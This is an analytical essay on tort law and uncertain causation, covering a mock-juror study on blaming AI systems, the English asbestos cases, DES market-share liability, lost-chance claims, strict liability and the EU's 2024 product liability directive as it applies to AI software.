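Jurors may still blame the machine. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American adults to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. Each read two of four stories, which were about a faked kidnapping using a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the others.

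Of the 190 people whose answers on both stories passed a comprehension check, 69, or 36%, gave the system some of the fault at least once. They did this in about 40% of judgments about the manuscript but in fewer than 10% of those about the weight-loss plan. One participant came very close to saying that the software's choice broke the chain of causation. This person gave the system 65% of the fault for deleting the data and wanted no separate blame for the company, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

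Three participants began with identical judgments about the manuscript and then divided the system's 15% quite differently:

| Share of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Deployer takes the system's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | None |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | None |
| Victim and user take more, deployer less | 25% | 30% | 45% | None |

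These choices affect what a victim receives, because most American states reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's own share of the fault. A victim who lost $100,000 would recover up to $90,000 if the deployer took the system's share, but only $75,000 under the division in the last row.

Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". If we assume the deployer should take on all the system's fault, some of it leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). But a juror who scales up everyone's share proportionally has not obviously treated the victim unfairly. When the researchers allowed for such scaling, they found leakage in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

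The 27% is the better measure of whether people shift blame to victims and users when they can't blame the machine, and even that may be too high. Every participant answered again after learning that the system could not bear fault, so the study had no comparison group to show how much people change their answers when they merely repeat the task. The participants also judged short stories online, without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors.

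The researchers then explained how a verdict would translate into money. Some participants learned about rules under which a small change in fault makes a large difference, such as the rule that victims who are even slightly at fault recover nothing. These participants rarely moved their percentages across the threshold that would change the award. A few states still bar slightly at-fault victims from recovering anything, so a juror there who shifts even 1% of a machine's fault onto a previously faultless victim could cost that victim the entire award.

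## Proving a cause when only the risk is known

The jurors in that study read how each harm had happened before they divided the fault. A family suing the water company would have to prove how the harm happened, but they know only that the illness sometimes comes from the company's water.

In an average year, 1.365 residents die of the illness, and the company causes 0.365 of those deaths. Without further evidence, the probability that it caused any particular death is 0.365 ÷ 1.365, or about 27%. This is below the civil standard of more probable than not. Every family has the same evidence, so they all lose, and the company never pays anything even though it causes about one death every three years.

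Courts make mistakes in other cases as well, but some of those favour claimants and some favour defendants. Here every mistake favours the company.

### The probability of causation

Epidemiologists study how diseases are distributed by comparing people exposed to something with similar people who were not. The *relative risk*, or RR, is the rate of disease with the exposure (r₁) divided by the rate without it (r₀). For the water company it is 1.365 ÷ 1 = 1.365. Out of every r₁ cases among exposed people, r₀ would have happened anyway and the exposure accounts for the rest. So:

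probability of causation = (r₁ − r₀) / r₁ = (RR − 1) / RR

This passes one half when RR passes 2, which is why lawyers speak of a "doubles the risk" test.

Lord Rodger worked through an example in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). A hundred men work in brick dust. If they can shower after work, 30 of them get dermatitis, and if they can't, 70 do. Of those 70, 30 would have had it anyway and 40 have it only because there were no showers. If a man has dermatitis and his employer provided no showers, the chance that the lack of showers caused it is therefore 40 in 70, or 57%.

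A worker who sues is already ill, so the court needs to know what share of such illnesses the employer caused. In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), Lord Salmon instead used the chance that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. He imagined an employer who raised the risk of dermatitis from 52% to 90%, and thought this employer would not be liable under the ordinary test, but that one who raised the risk from 48% to 60% would be. Yet the first employer caused 38/90, or 42%, of the illnesses, and the second only 12/60, or 20%. Both shares are under half because neither employer doubled the risk, so neither should be liable under the test.

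### When the formula misleads

According to a comment in the 2005 draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, American courts generally let a jury find for the claimant if group studies show that the risk more than doubled. The comment adds that the studies must have found a genuine causal relationship and measured the increase reasonably well. In *Sienkiewicz*, Lord Phillips thought a relative risk only just above 2 was a tenuous basis for a finding, partly because a study may be too small to be representative.

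The claimant also has to resemble the people in the study. The probability may be quite different for someone who received a smaller dose, was older or was in worse health. Ruling out other causes also changes the figure. Suppose a rare inherited condition accounts for three-quarters of the ordinary deaths in the city, and tests show that Mrs Ahmed did not have it. The remaining ordinary causes kill only 0.25 residents a year, so the probability that the company killed her is 0.365 ÷ 0.615, or 59%, and her family would win.

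The formula can also miss deaths that an exposure brings forward. If the poison killed only people who would have died of the same illness later that year, the yearly total would still be one death. The relative risk would be 1 and the formula would give a probability of causation of zero, even though the company's poison had shortened people's lives by months.

The 27% figure is an average over days with a release and days without one. Suppose victims die on the day they drink the water and a sensor records every release. On a day with a release, the expected number of deaths from the illness is 1 from the poison and 1/365 from other causes. The probability that the company caused any given death from the illness that day is therefore 365/366, or 99.7%. On any other day, it is zero. The families have difficulty proving the cause largely because there was no sensor, which the company could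 have installed.

Some judges doubt that statistics alone should ever be enough. In an example that Lord Phillips retells, a town has three blue taxis and one yellow one, and a taxi of unknown colour runs someone down. Making the blue company pay merely because it owns 75% of the taxis would be odd. He points out that the number of taxis is a poor guide to the risk, because how carefully each company's drivers drive matters more. That objection would not apply if the drivers were all equally careful, but the blue company would then pay for every unwitnessed accident while causing only three-quarters of them, and the yellow company would never pay.

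Lord Rodger went further, arguing that the dermatitis figures show that a worker is probably one of the 40 but do not prove that he is. Lord Phillips was more willing to treat a probability above one half as proof, provided the data were sound. A witness who is right nine times in ten can help a court tell one accident from another, whereas a reliable population figure of 90% is the same for every claimant. Apart from that difference, it is hard to see why the figure should count for less.

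### Asbestos: from the disease to the risk

English judges faced this problem in a series of asbestos cases. Asbestos causes nearly all cases of mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that usually appears decades after exposure. Breathing in more asbestos makes the disease more likely but not more severe. Many victims worked for several employers who carelessly exposed them, and doctors cannot tell whose asbestos caused the disease.

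#### Fairchild (2002)

*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), a House of Lords case, concerned three such workers. Arthur Fairchild, who died at 60, had cut asbestos sheeting for a builder and may earlier have built packing cases for ovens lined with asbestos. Thomas Fox worked with asbestos insulation for up to two years in the 1950s, then spent 34 years in the Liverpool docks, where he regularly moved asbestos cargo. Mr Matthews was exposed for four years at a cement company and for five or six weeks at a pipe factory. He had also been exposed at an earlier employer that he could no longer sue.

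The Court of Appeal rejected all three claims because no claimant could show which exposure had caused the mesothelioma. The House of Lords allowed them, holding that it was enough for a defendant to have materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham observed that under the Court of Appeal's approach, an employer could escape all mesothelioma claims by hiring only people whom someone else had already exposed. Nobody tried to work out each defendant's share of the risk.

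Most of the judges based liability on the increase in risk, though two treated that increase as legal proof that the defendant had contributed to the disease. Nobody argued that a defendant should pay less than the whole loss.

The exception would probably not help the water company's victims. In *Wilsher* (1988), a premature baby went blind after a hospital carelessly gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions could also have blinded him. The House of Lords would not hold the hospital liable merely for adding a fifth possible cause. Judges later explained that the exception applies only when the competing causes work in the same way. If the ordinary illness comes from a virus, the families are in the baby's position, but they have a better case if it comes from small amounts of the same poison that occur naturally in the city's wells.

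#### Barker and the Compensation Act (2006)

Mr Barker was exposed to asbestos for six weeks at one company in 1958, for about six months at another in 1962, and for at least three short periods between 1968 and 1975, when he was self-employed and did not protect himself properly. The first company was insolvent. The lower courts had ordered the second, by then called Corus, to pay for the whole loss, less 20% for his own carelessness.

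In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the majority of the House of Lords decided that Corus should pay only for its share of the risk. Lord Hoffmann pointed out that the chance of a death can be divided among several employers even though the death itself cannot, much as people who buy different numbers of raffle tickets have different chances of winning. He thought it fair to make someone who certainly caused a harm pay for all of it, even if others caused it too, but unfair to do the same to someone who may only have caused it.

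Liability was therefore for the risk, although a worker could claim only after developing the disease. Lady Hale agreed with dividing the damages but thought the injury was still the disease. Lord Rodger dissented.

The decision reduced compensation for families whose relatives had worked for companies that no longer existed. In one of the two appeals heard with Barker's, insolvent employers accounted for 83.22% of the time Mr Patterson had been exposed, so his family would receive about 17% of his loss if a court divided it by time alone. In the other, the five companies that Mr Murray's family had sued accounted for 42.5% of the time he had been exposed.

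Parliament reversed this result for mesothelioma the same year. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, anyone liable for exposing a victim must pay for all the damage and can then seek contributions from others who are liable. The Act left judges to decide who is liable. A company can therefore be held liable for increasing the risk and have to pay full damages for the disease.

#### Sienkiewicz (2011)

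Enid Costello worked mostly in the office of a factory that made steel drums, and died of mesothelioma at 74. She breathed in small amounts of asbestos when she walked around the factory and, like everyone else, from the general atmosphere. The trial judge found that the factory had raised her risk from 24 in a million to 28.39 in a million, an increase of 18%. The probability that the factory's asbestos caused her disease was therefore 4.39 ÷ 28.39, or about 15%. The judge dismissed the claim because the factory had not doubled her risk.

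The Supreme Court held the company liable in full. Lord Phillips explained that courts could use exposure to divide up the risk but not to decide who had probably caused the disease, because too little was known about mesothelioma. Scientists had given up the theory that a single fibre triggers it, and early and late exposures might work together, so a company's share of the asbestos might not match the probability that its asbestos was a cause. He admitted that *Fairchild* and the 2006 Act together had "draconian consequences" for employers responsible for only a small part of an exposure.

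This is a good reason to distrust the 15%, but the true figure could be lower as well as higher. Mrs Costello's family received full compensation on a probability of about 15%, even though a family in the water company's city would get nothing at 27%.

#### Heneghan (2016)

James Heneghan, a smoker, died of lung cancer after working with asbestos for many employers. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks Ltd & Ors* (2016), the Court of Appeal separated the question of what had caused the cancer from the question of whose asbestos was responsible. Asbestos had raised his risk more than fivefold, which makes the probability that it was a cause at least (5 − 1) ÷ 5, or 80%. Both sides accepted that asbestos was a cause.

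The six companies his family sued accounted for 35.2% of his total asbestos exposure, with individual shares between 2.5% and 10.1%. An employer they had not sued accounted for another 56%. The family argued that each company's fibres had contributed to the cancer, so each should pay the full £175,000. They relied on a 1956 decision about a lung disease that gets worse as the sufferer inhales more silica dust. The court replied that more asbestos raises the risk of lung cancer but not its severity, and that nobody could show that any one company's fibres had played a part.

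It therefore applied *Fairchild*, but it also followed *Barker*, because the 2006 Act covers only mesothelioma. Liability was for the risk, and the companies together owed

0.352 × £175,000 = £61,600

The court treated a probability of at least 80% as a certainty when it decided that asbestos was a cause, but it divided the damages by exact shares when it decided who should pay. If the probability was exactly 80% and the court had also reduced the damages in proportion to it, the companies would have owed about 28% of the loss, or £49,000.

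English law has no single principle for these diseases. The same exposure can make a company liable for the whole loss if the worker develops mesothelioma, but for only a few per cent of it if he develops lung cancer. The main reason is that Parliament legislated for full liability in mesothelioma cases but not in lung cancer cases.

### Market shares

American courts faced a similar problem with DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to pregnant women. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer and other conditions many years later. About 300 companies had made the drug over 24 years, and most daughters could not find out which company had made the pills their mothers took.

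The *Restatement* shifts the burden of proof to the defendants if a claimant sues everyone who might have caused the harm and shows that all of them acted wrongly. A daughter harmed by a drug her mother took could hardly sue all 300 companies that might have made it, many of which had closed. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug instead. Each company would pay a part of her loss equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took.

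Suppose a company sold 10% of the drug and a thousand daughters each suffered the same loss. The company probably injured about a hundred of them. If it pays each daughter a tenth of her loss, it pays the equivalent of a hundred daughters' full losses. This is the right total, even though the company almost certainly pays some daughters it never harmed.

California's judges confirmed in 1988 that no company had to cover the shares of companies missing from the case. New York's highest court adopted a similar rule in 1989, but held companies liable even if they could prove they had not made the pills a particular mother took. New York's rule therefore bases liability less on the injury and more on the risk each company created for the public.

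Gerecke, in *Risk Exposure as Injury* (1990), calls this the problem of the indeterminate defendant, because the daughter knows that the drug harmed her but not who made it. The water company presents the problem of the indeterminate plaintiff, since everyone knows who released the poison but not whom it killed. Gerecke thinks courts should treat the two alike and award a claimant 30% of the damages if there is a 30% chance that the defendant caused the injury.

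The water company's case still differs in one important way, because most of the money would go to families whose relatives died of ordinary causes. All the daughters in the example were wrongfully injured by one drug company or another, so the money went only to victims of wrongdoing.

### Losing a chance of recovery

Patients face the same obstacle when a doctor's mistake makes a poor outlook worse. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor told Malcolm Gregg that a cancerous lump under his arm was harmless, which delayed his treatment by about nine months. The trial judge found that the delay had reduced his chance of surviving for ten years from 42% to 25%. He would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment, so he could not prove that the delay had changed the outcome.

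He argued that the lost chance was itself an injury. The House of Lords rejected this argument by three votes to two. Lord Hoffmann later explained in *Barker* that there was no conceptual objection to compensating people for lost chances, but that doing so in his case would have extended the *Fairchild* exception to all medical negligence, if not further.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court took the opposite view in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). Kimiyoshi Matsuyama died of stomach cancer after his doctor had failed to investigate his symptoms. The jury found that he had had a 37.5% chance of surviving when the doctor was negligent, and valued the full loss from his death at $875,000. The court upheld an award for the lost chance of

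0.375 × $875,000 = $328,125

In England his family would have received nothing for the lost chance. The Massachusetts judges limited their decision to medical negligence, where a patient goes to a doctor to improve the odds.

Among a hundred patients with Gregg's outlook, the delay would on average leave 17 fewer alive after ten years. None of the hundred could recover damages for this in England, so a doctor could be careless with all of them and owe nothing for those 17 deaths. Lord Hoffmann was right that a rule compensating for lost chances would be hard to confine to a few cases, but that objection is about cost and disruption to the law, not about whether the 17 lost anything.

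The English rule is easier to defend in *Hotson*, a 1987 case about a 13-year-old boy who injured his hip falling from a tree. A hospital failed to diagnose the injury for five days, and he was left permanently disabled. The trial judge awarded him 25% of his damages because there was a 25% chance that prompt treatment would have saved the hip. The House of Lords awarded nothing. When the boy reached the hospital, either enough blood vessels were intact to save the hip or they were not, so in the judges' view the 25% reflected the doctors' uncertainty rather than a chance he had lost. Some of the uncertainty about a cancer patient's outcome may be real chance, as with the philosophers' lotteries, but courts can seldom tell how much.

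### Paying nothing, everything or a share

Imagine two hundred cities, each with a water company like the one in the example. In an average year, 273 residents die of the illness, 73 from poisoned water and 200 from other causes. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the possible rules have these results:

| Rule | Family of a poisoned resident | Family of another resident who died | Total the companies pay |
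|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect evidence | $10 million | Nothing | $730 million |
| More likely than not | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Full payment for raising the risk | $10 million | $10 million | $2.73 billion |
| *Proportionate liability* | $2.67 million | $2.67 million | $730 million |

Under proportionate liability, a company pays a share of each loss equal to the probability that the company caused it. The companies' total payments equal the expected harm they cause, but 73% of the money goes to families they never harmed, and each poisoned resident's family receives $7.33 million less than its loss.

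Defenders of the ordinary rule can even claim that its total error is smaller. The ordinary rule pays nothing, which leaves 73 families $10 million short each, a total error of $730 million. Proportionate liability underpays those families by about $535 million and pays another $535 million to families who are owed nothing, a total error of about $1.07 billion.

Proportionate liability also faces an objection of principle. Many philosophers of tort law, including Ernest Weinrib, think that its purpose is *corrective justice*, which requires a person who wrongfully injures someone to repair that injury. The wrongdoer owes that repair to the injured person because of the injury. On this view, proportionate liability is closer to a tax on danger than to compensation, because a company that pays $2.67 million to the family of someone who died of a virus repairs neither an injury it caused them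 nor the death of a resident it poisoned.

One answer is that the company wronged every resident by exposing them to the risk without a good enough reason. But then it is unclear why only the families of people who died of the illness should be paid. Dividing the expected loss equally would give each of the million residents $3.65 a year, whether or not they fell ill. The law also seldom lets people claim compensation before they are injured.

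The better reply is that a company has no financial reason to prevent deaths it never pays for. Under the ordinary rule, the water company saves $1 million a year by refusing to make the repair and owes the families nothing. Under proportionate liability, it would owe them $3.65 million a year on average, so the repair would pay for itself. The Carroll Towing formula requires the same comparison, but under proportionate liability the company itself pays if it gets the comparison wrong.

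Under the ordinary rule, a small change in risk can also greatly change what the company owes. If the faulty stage killed 0.99 residents a year, the company would pay nothing. If it killed 1.01, every family could show that the company had more than doubled the risk, and the company would owe $20.1 million a year for $10.1 million of harm. The company could again owe nothing if the ordinary illness became more common, for example because another factory polluted the air. Lord Bingham's employer, who hires only workers already exposed to asbestos, would benefit in the same way.

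Someone committed to corrective justice could accept all this and propose a fine instead. A fine of $3.65 million a year would deter the company just as well without giving money to people it did not injure. But the families of poisoned residents would then get nothing, which does little for corrective justice. If no better evidence is possible and the same company creates the same risk year after year, proportionate liability seems the fairest available rule, because it gives the real victims at least some compensation.

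The water company could get better evidence, though, by installing a sensor that would identify nearly all the victims. Until it did, a court could presume that the company caused every death from the illness. The company would then owe $13.65 million a year without a sensor and about $3.65 million with one, and the smaller sum would go almost entirely to the families of people it had poisoned.

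## Owing compensation for a risk one was allowed to take

A sensor would identify the people the water company killed, but the company might still deny owing their families anything. Suppose it has installed a sensor and may leave the faulty stage running, because the only effective repair costs $5 million a year and the residents know about the fault and keep the savings. The sensor then records a release, and Mrs Ahmed dies. The company tells her family that it is very sorry but did nothing wrong.

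In many accident cases, having been allowed to take the risk is a complete defence. In *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), reprinted in Witt and Tani's *Liability for Unintentional Harms*, a man was separating two fighting dogs with a stick when he accidentally hit the other dog's owner in the eye. The highest court in Massachusetts held that he owed nothing if he had been doing something lawful with ordinary care.

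Sixty years later, in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a Minnesota court made a shipowner pay for damage his ship did to someone else's dock, even though he had acted reasonably in keeping it tied there to save it from a storm. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, attributes the shipowner's liability to the private benefit he gained by saving his own property at the dock owner's expense.

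The water company resembles the shipowner more than the man with the stick, because it knowingly exposes other people to danger to save money. But courts have not extended the shipowner's duty to compensate to everyone who endangers others for a good reason. In 1941 a New York court excused a taxi driver who jumped out of his cab to escape an armed robber and let the cab run onto the pavement. Simons finds it hard to explain why someone who knowingly damages property to save himself must pay when someone who only creates a serious risk need not.

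The company's argument for running the stage is compatible with compensating the families of the people it kills, because leaving the fault alone would still save money. At $10 million a death, compensation would cost an average of $3.65 million a year, $1.35 million less than the repair. If residents financed the compensation through their bills, each would still save $1.35 a year.

### Fifty cents for an arm

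Endörfer uses the case of Jeb, the farmer who never flies and loses an arm to aircraft debris, to argue that some moral theories cannot explain why victims like him should receive proper compensation. He assumes that $500,000 would fully compensate Jeb, in Robert Nozick's sense of leaving him no worse off than if the planes had never flown. He also assumes that people can owe compensation without having done anything wrong.

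Ex ante contractualists, who judge each person's complaint before anyone is hurt, can explain why Jeb should get something. He would rather live under a rule that permits flying with compensation than under one that permits it without. The difficulty is what form the compensation should take. An airline could pay $500,000 to each person who is injured. Or it could pay 50 cents to each of the ten million people under the flight paths and nothing more to anyone who is hurt. Each of them has a one in a million chance of injury, so beforehand the first scheme is worth

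1/1,000,000 × $500,000 = $0.50

to each person. Someone who cares only about the average result has no reason to prefer either scheme, and if the airline raises the advance payment to $1, that person should choose the dollar. Jeb then loses his arm, and the airline tells him that it has already paid him. Endörfer calls this the *callousness objection*. Ex post contractualists avoid it because a dollar does almost nothing to answer the complaint of someone who has lost an arm.

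An ex ante contractualist could reply that everyone has a general duty to help people in serious trouble when they can easily do so. Endörfer argues that the theory is still callous if this duty requires only a lift to the hospital. If it requires a payment of $500,000, ex post contractualists can permit flying on the same terms, so the ex ante version is no longer more permissive.

The second half of the dilemma is less damaging than he suggests, because the ex ante version would still be more permissive about deaths, which nobody can fully compensate. The reply has a different weakness, which is that a general duty to help falls on anyone who can help, including people who have never been near an airport, but Jeb's claim seems to be against the people who fly over his field.

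Perhaps the people under the flight paths could reject the advance payment because they would worry about being injured and left with nothing. Endörfer says the airline could add a little money for the worry, which seems right when the risk is one in a million. Beforehand, a package of both the 50 cents and the $500,000 is worth $1 to each person, so a flat payment slightly above $1 would again be preferable.

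The best reply is that people sensibly dislike large losses and would rather be insured. Endörfer answers that some advance payment, perhaps $10,000, would still persuade them to give up the insurance. At that price the airline would have to pay $100 billion instead of about $5 million. He thinks contractualists cannot object to the total, because only the burden on each individual counts, and each passenger's share may be small. But if 100 million passengers split the cost, each would pay $1,000 instead of 5 cents.

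A smaller payment does not fully fix his argument. Suppose $2 is just enough to make people under the flight paths indifferent between cash and insurance. Each passenger would then pay 20 cents for the cash scheme or 5 cents for the insurance. The people on the ground have no complaint against either, so the passengers' complaint about the extra 15 cents favors the insurance, and Jeb gets his $500,000.

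Ex ante contractualists can therefore sometimes justify paying Jeb properly, but their reason is strange. He would receive $500,000 because insurance happened to be the cheapest way to satisfy everyone beforehand. A more natural reason to pay him is that he lost an arm so that other people could fly.

Endörfer thinks it would be callous to leave Jeb with the small payment even if he had chosen it himself. This claim is less convincing, because a man who understands an offer of insurance and turns it down has a weaker complaint later, though nobody made Jeb such an offer.

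Compensation does not make every risk acceptable. In another of Endörfer's examples, someone loads five of a revolver's six chambers, aims at a stranger's legs and pulls the trigger, intending to pay for any injury. This is wrong no matter how generous the payment. Compensation matters when there is already some reason to allow the activity.

The water company could tell Mrs Ahmed's family that she had been compensated in advance, because she saved $5 a year for taking a risk worth $3.65. This is the same argument as the airline's dollar, except that she knew about the fault. Money can't make up for her death, but it can replace her family's lost income and pay for the funeral.

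### Dangerous activities and careful people

*Strict liability* is a duty to pay for harm even when one took all reasonable care. The classic English case is the House of Lords' *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner had built a reservoir, and water escaped from it through disused shafts into his neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay although he had not been careless himself. Under the resulting rule, as Thomson describes it in *The rule in Rylands v Fletcher*, people who make a "non-natural" use of their land by keeping something there that is likely to do mischief if it escapes must pay for the natural consequences of an escape.

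English judges have narrowed the rule about escaping water so much that it would not help Mrs Ahmed's family. In *Transco plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council*, which the House of Lords decided in 2003, water leaking from a pipe that served a block of flats made an embankment collapse and left a gas main unsupported. The gas company lost its claim against the council for the cost of making the main safe. Lord Bingham said that the rule applies only to an "extraordinary and unusual" use of land, and supplying homes with water is not such a use. The judges also made clear, as Estates Gazette reported, that nobody can use the rule to claim for personal injury.

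The American equivalent covers "abnormally dangerous" activities. Under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity qualifies if

- it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and
- it is not in common use.

Blasting with explosives is the standard example. The water company's process probably passes the first part of the test, because people keep dying even though the repair is not worth its cost. It would probably fail the second part, because water mains reach most homes, and the drafters treated gas mains and electric wires as common for that reason, even if only one company runs them.

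Simons objects that if these companies are spared because their customers benefit, the test should refer to that benefit and not to how common the activity is. Another section of the *Restatement* does roughly this, since it bars people who approach a dangerous activity to get something out of it from relying on strict liability. Some American states make airlines pay for damage on the ground without proof of negligence but require injured passengers to prove it. Jeb would have a good claim in one of those states.

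#### The leaking tank car

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge known for his economic approach to law, argued influentially for keeping strict liability rare in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* (1990). *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007) recounts the case. In January 1979 a railway tank car began leaking acrylonitrile, a flammable and highly toxic chemical, at a rail yard in suburban Chicago. Some three thousand residents had to leave. Nobody was hurt, but the railway spent almost $1 million on the clean-up and sued Cyanamid, which had made the chemical and loaded the car. The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable, but the appeals court reversed.

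Posner thought strict liability was useful when care could not prevent an accident but moving or reducing the activity could. His example was a nineteenth-century balloonist who landed in a New York vegetable garden, where a crowd trampled the plants. Care would not have let him control where he landed, but he could have flown in the countryside. The tank car, by contrast, leaked because somebody had been careless, and a well-maintained car would hardly ever leak. Sending the chemical around Chicago might not have been safer, since the detour could have meant a longer journey on worse track.

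Sykes thinks Posner reached a sensible result but doubts the value of the older six-factor test Posner applied. He suggests a simpler ground for the decision, that the railway was in the business of moving such chemicals and had accepted the risk. Bogus (2023) argues in *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* that the opinion has made courts much too reluctant to call activities abnormally dangerous.

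Posner rejected strict liability because ordinary care would have prevented the leak. That reasoning is not much help to the water company, which has already made every repair the Carroll Towing formula requires and still expects to kill someone about every three years. A court that looks only for negligence will not hold the company liable for those deaths.

### Why make a careful company pay?

One answer is fairness. In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that people should pay for harm when they impose risks that their victims do not impose on them. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, so neither can complain much about the other's careful driving. A quarry owner who uses explosives endangers his neighbours far more than they endanger him. The risks to Jeb and Mrs Ahmed are also one-sided, since he does not endanger airline passengers and she did not endanger the water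 company's directors.

Simons accepts that this explains a good deal of the law, but notes that it would also justify making careful drivers compensate the pedestrians they hit, at least pedestrians who never drive. Courts generally do not require this. He also considers whether it matters who gets the benefit. A company whose shareholders keep the $5 million looks much more like the shipowner at the dock than one that passes the savings on to its customers. But "benefit" is hard to define. Everyone may gain a little from cheaper buildings when builders use explosives, and Mike Tyson might have counted his pet tiger's company as a benefit.

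Fletcher's argument is weakest for residents who share the savings, because they have all taken the same risk. Even then, one family loses someone while everyone else keeps the $5, which seems a good reason for the other residents to compensate that family through their water bills.

#### How many blasts?

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that a negligence rule gives a business that takes proper care no financial reason to consider whether it is doing too much of a dangerous activity, because it pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

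A hypothetical quarry takes every worthwhile precaution, but each blast still causes an average of $4,000 in harm to the neighbours. The first blast of the week earns the quarry $10,000, and later ones earn less because it blasts the best rock first.

| Blast | Profit before compensation | Expected harm | Gain to quarry and neighbours together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
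| Second | $7,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| Third | $5,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Fourth | $3,000 | $4,000 | −$1,000 |
| Fifth | $1,000 | $4,000 | −$3,000 |

Under a negligence rule, the quarry sets off all five blasts. It earns $26,000, the neighbours lose $20,000, and the overall gain is $6,000. Under strict liability, the quarry must pay $4,000 in compensation for each blast, so it stops after the third. It earns $22,000 before paying compensation, the neighbours are compensated for their full $12,000 loss, and the overall gain rises to $10,000.

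A court could in principle reach the same result by calling the fourth blast negligent, but it would need to know what each blast was worth to the quarry. Judges and juries are poorly placed to decide how much business a firm should do. Under strict liability, the quarry makes that calculation itself, using figures it already has.

The argument works less well when victims could also avoid the harm. Posner remarked that living beside the Chicago rail yard was like building a house between the runways at O'Hare airport. If the neighbours know that someone will pay for all their losses, they have less reason to move. That concern is fair for damage to houses, but few people would accept a greater risk of dying because their families would receive compensation.

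Under strict liability, the water company would still pay $3.65 million in compensation rather than $5 million for the repair, but it would have a reason to try to invent a $3 million repair. Under the negligence rule, inventing one would only cost the company money, because it would then have to make the repair.

### Deployers who cannot pay

These incentives depend on the company having the money to pay compensation. Lawyers call someone with too few assets to be worth suing "judgment proof", and even a large company can be in that position if the harm is big enough.

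Take the imaginary fault with a 1 in 2.7 million chance each year of poisoning the entire city. At $10 million a death, the loss would be $10 trillion, and the expected loss is still $3.65 million a year. But if the company is worth $500 million, it can never pay more than that. Its expected payment is therefore about

$500 million ÷ 2.74 million ≈ $183 a year

A company that cared only about money would refuse to spend $200 a year to remove a fault that might kill a million people, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. Strict liability makes no difference, since that limit applies under any liability rule.

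One response is to make dangerous businesses carry insurance. An insurer will charge more to cover a dangerous plant and can insist on repairs before selling a policy. But no insurer could pay $10 trillion. For nuclear accidents, governments often cover losses above a ceiling on private insurance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers whether similar arrangements, including strict liability and shared compensation funds, could cover harm that artificial intelligence (AI) causes across borders. Insurers have begun offering policies for losses from chatbot errors, where it is fairly easy to tell who lost what.

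Tran sets out the options without recommending one, and questions why taxpayers should back a private technology that, unlike vaccination, is not clearly a public good. If the developer's own liability is capped, a public guarantee would help victims but give the developer no more reason to prevent the worst outcomes, unless the government charged for the guarantee according to the risk.

In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts hold AI developers strictly liable and award punitive damages when a system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Suppose one kind of failure causes a hundred $1 million accidents for every $1 billion disaster, and the developer could not pay for the disaster. Dividing the cost of the disaster among the small accidents adds $10 million to each. A court could therefore charge $11 million for every small accident, so that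 the developer would pay for the risk of the disaster before it happened.

This would work well if small failures came first and had the same causes as large ones, but it would fail if the first serious accident were the catastrophe. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and a jury's estimate might be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Compulsory insurance has a similar problem, but an insurer at least loses its own money when it guesses too low.

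### The European Union's new rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) broadens strict liability for companies selling products in Europe. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

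The main change is that software now clearly counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and AI developers count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that appear after the sale because of their updates, their failure to supply necessary safety updates, or a system's continued learning. The European Union adds in the preamble that a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer therefore cannot use Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap as a defence to a claim for compensation.

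The rules on proof change too. Once a claim looks plausible, the manufacturer must hand over relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume a defect. Courts must also presume that a defect caused the damage when the damage is of a kind the defect typically causes. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The manufacturer may try to disprove any of these presumptions.

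Water is also a product under the Directive, so Mrs Ahmed's family would have a good claim in Europe. Poisoned tap water is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the cost of the repair would not excuse the company. Without a sensor, the case would be harder. If the family could show that the water was defective, the court might presume that it killed her, but the company would reply that 73% of such deaths have other causes. The wording of the Directive does not settle whether that reply would be enough.

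Several defences remain. Manufacturers can avoid liability by proving that

- they never put the product on the market,
- the defect probably arose after the product left their control,
- the defect resulted from complying with the law, or
- nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

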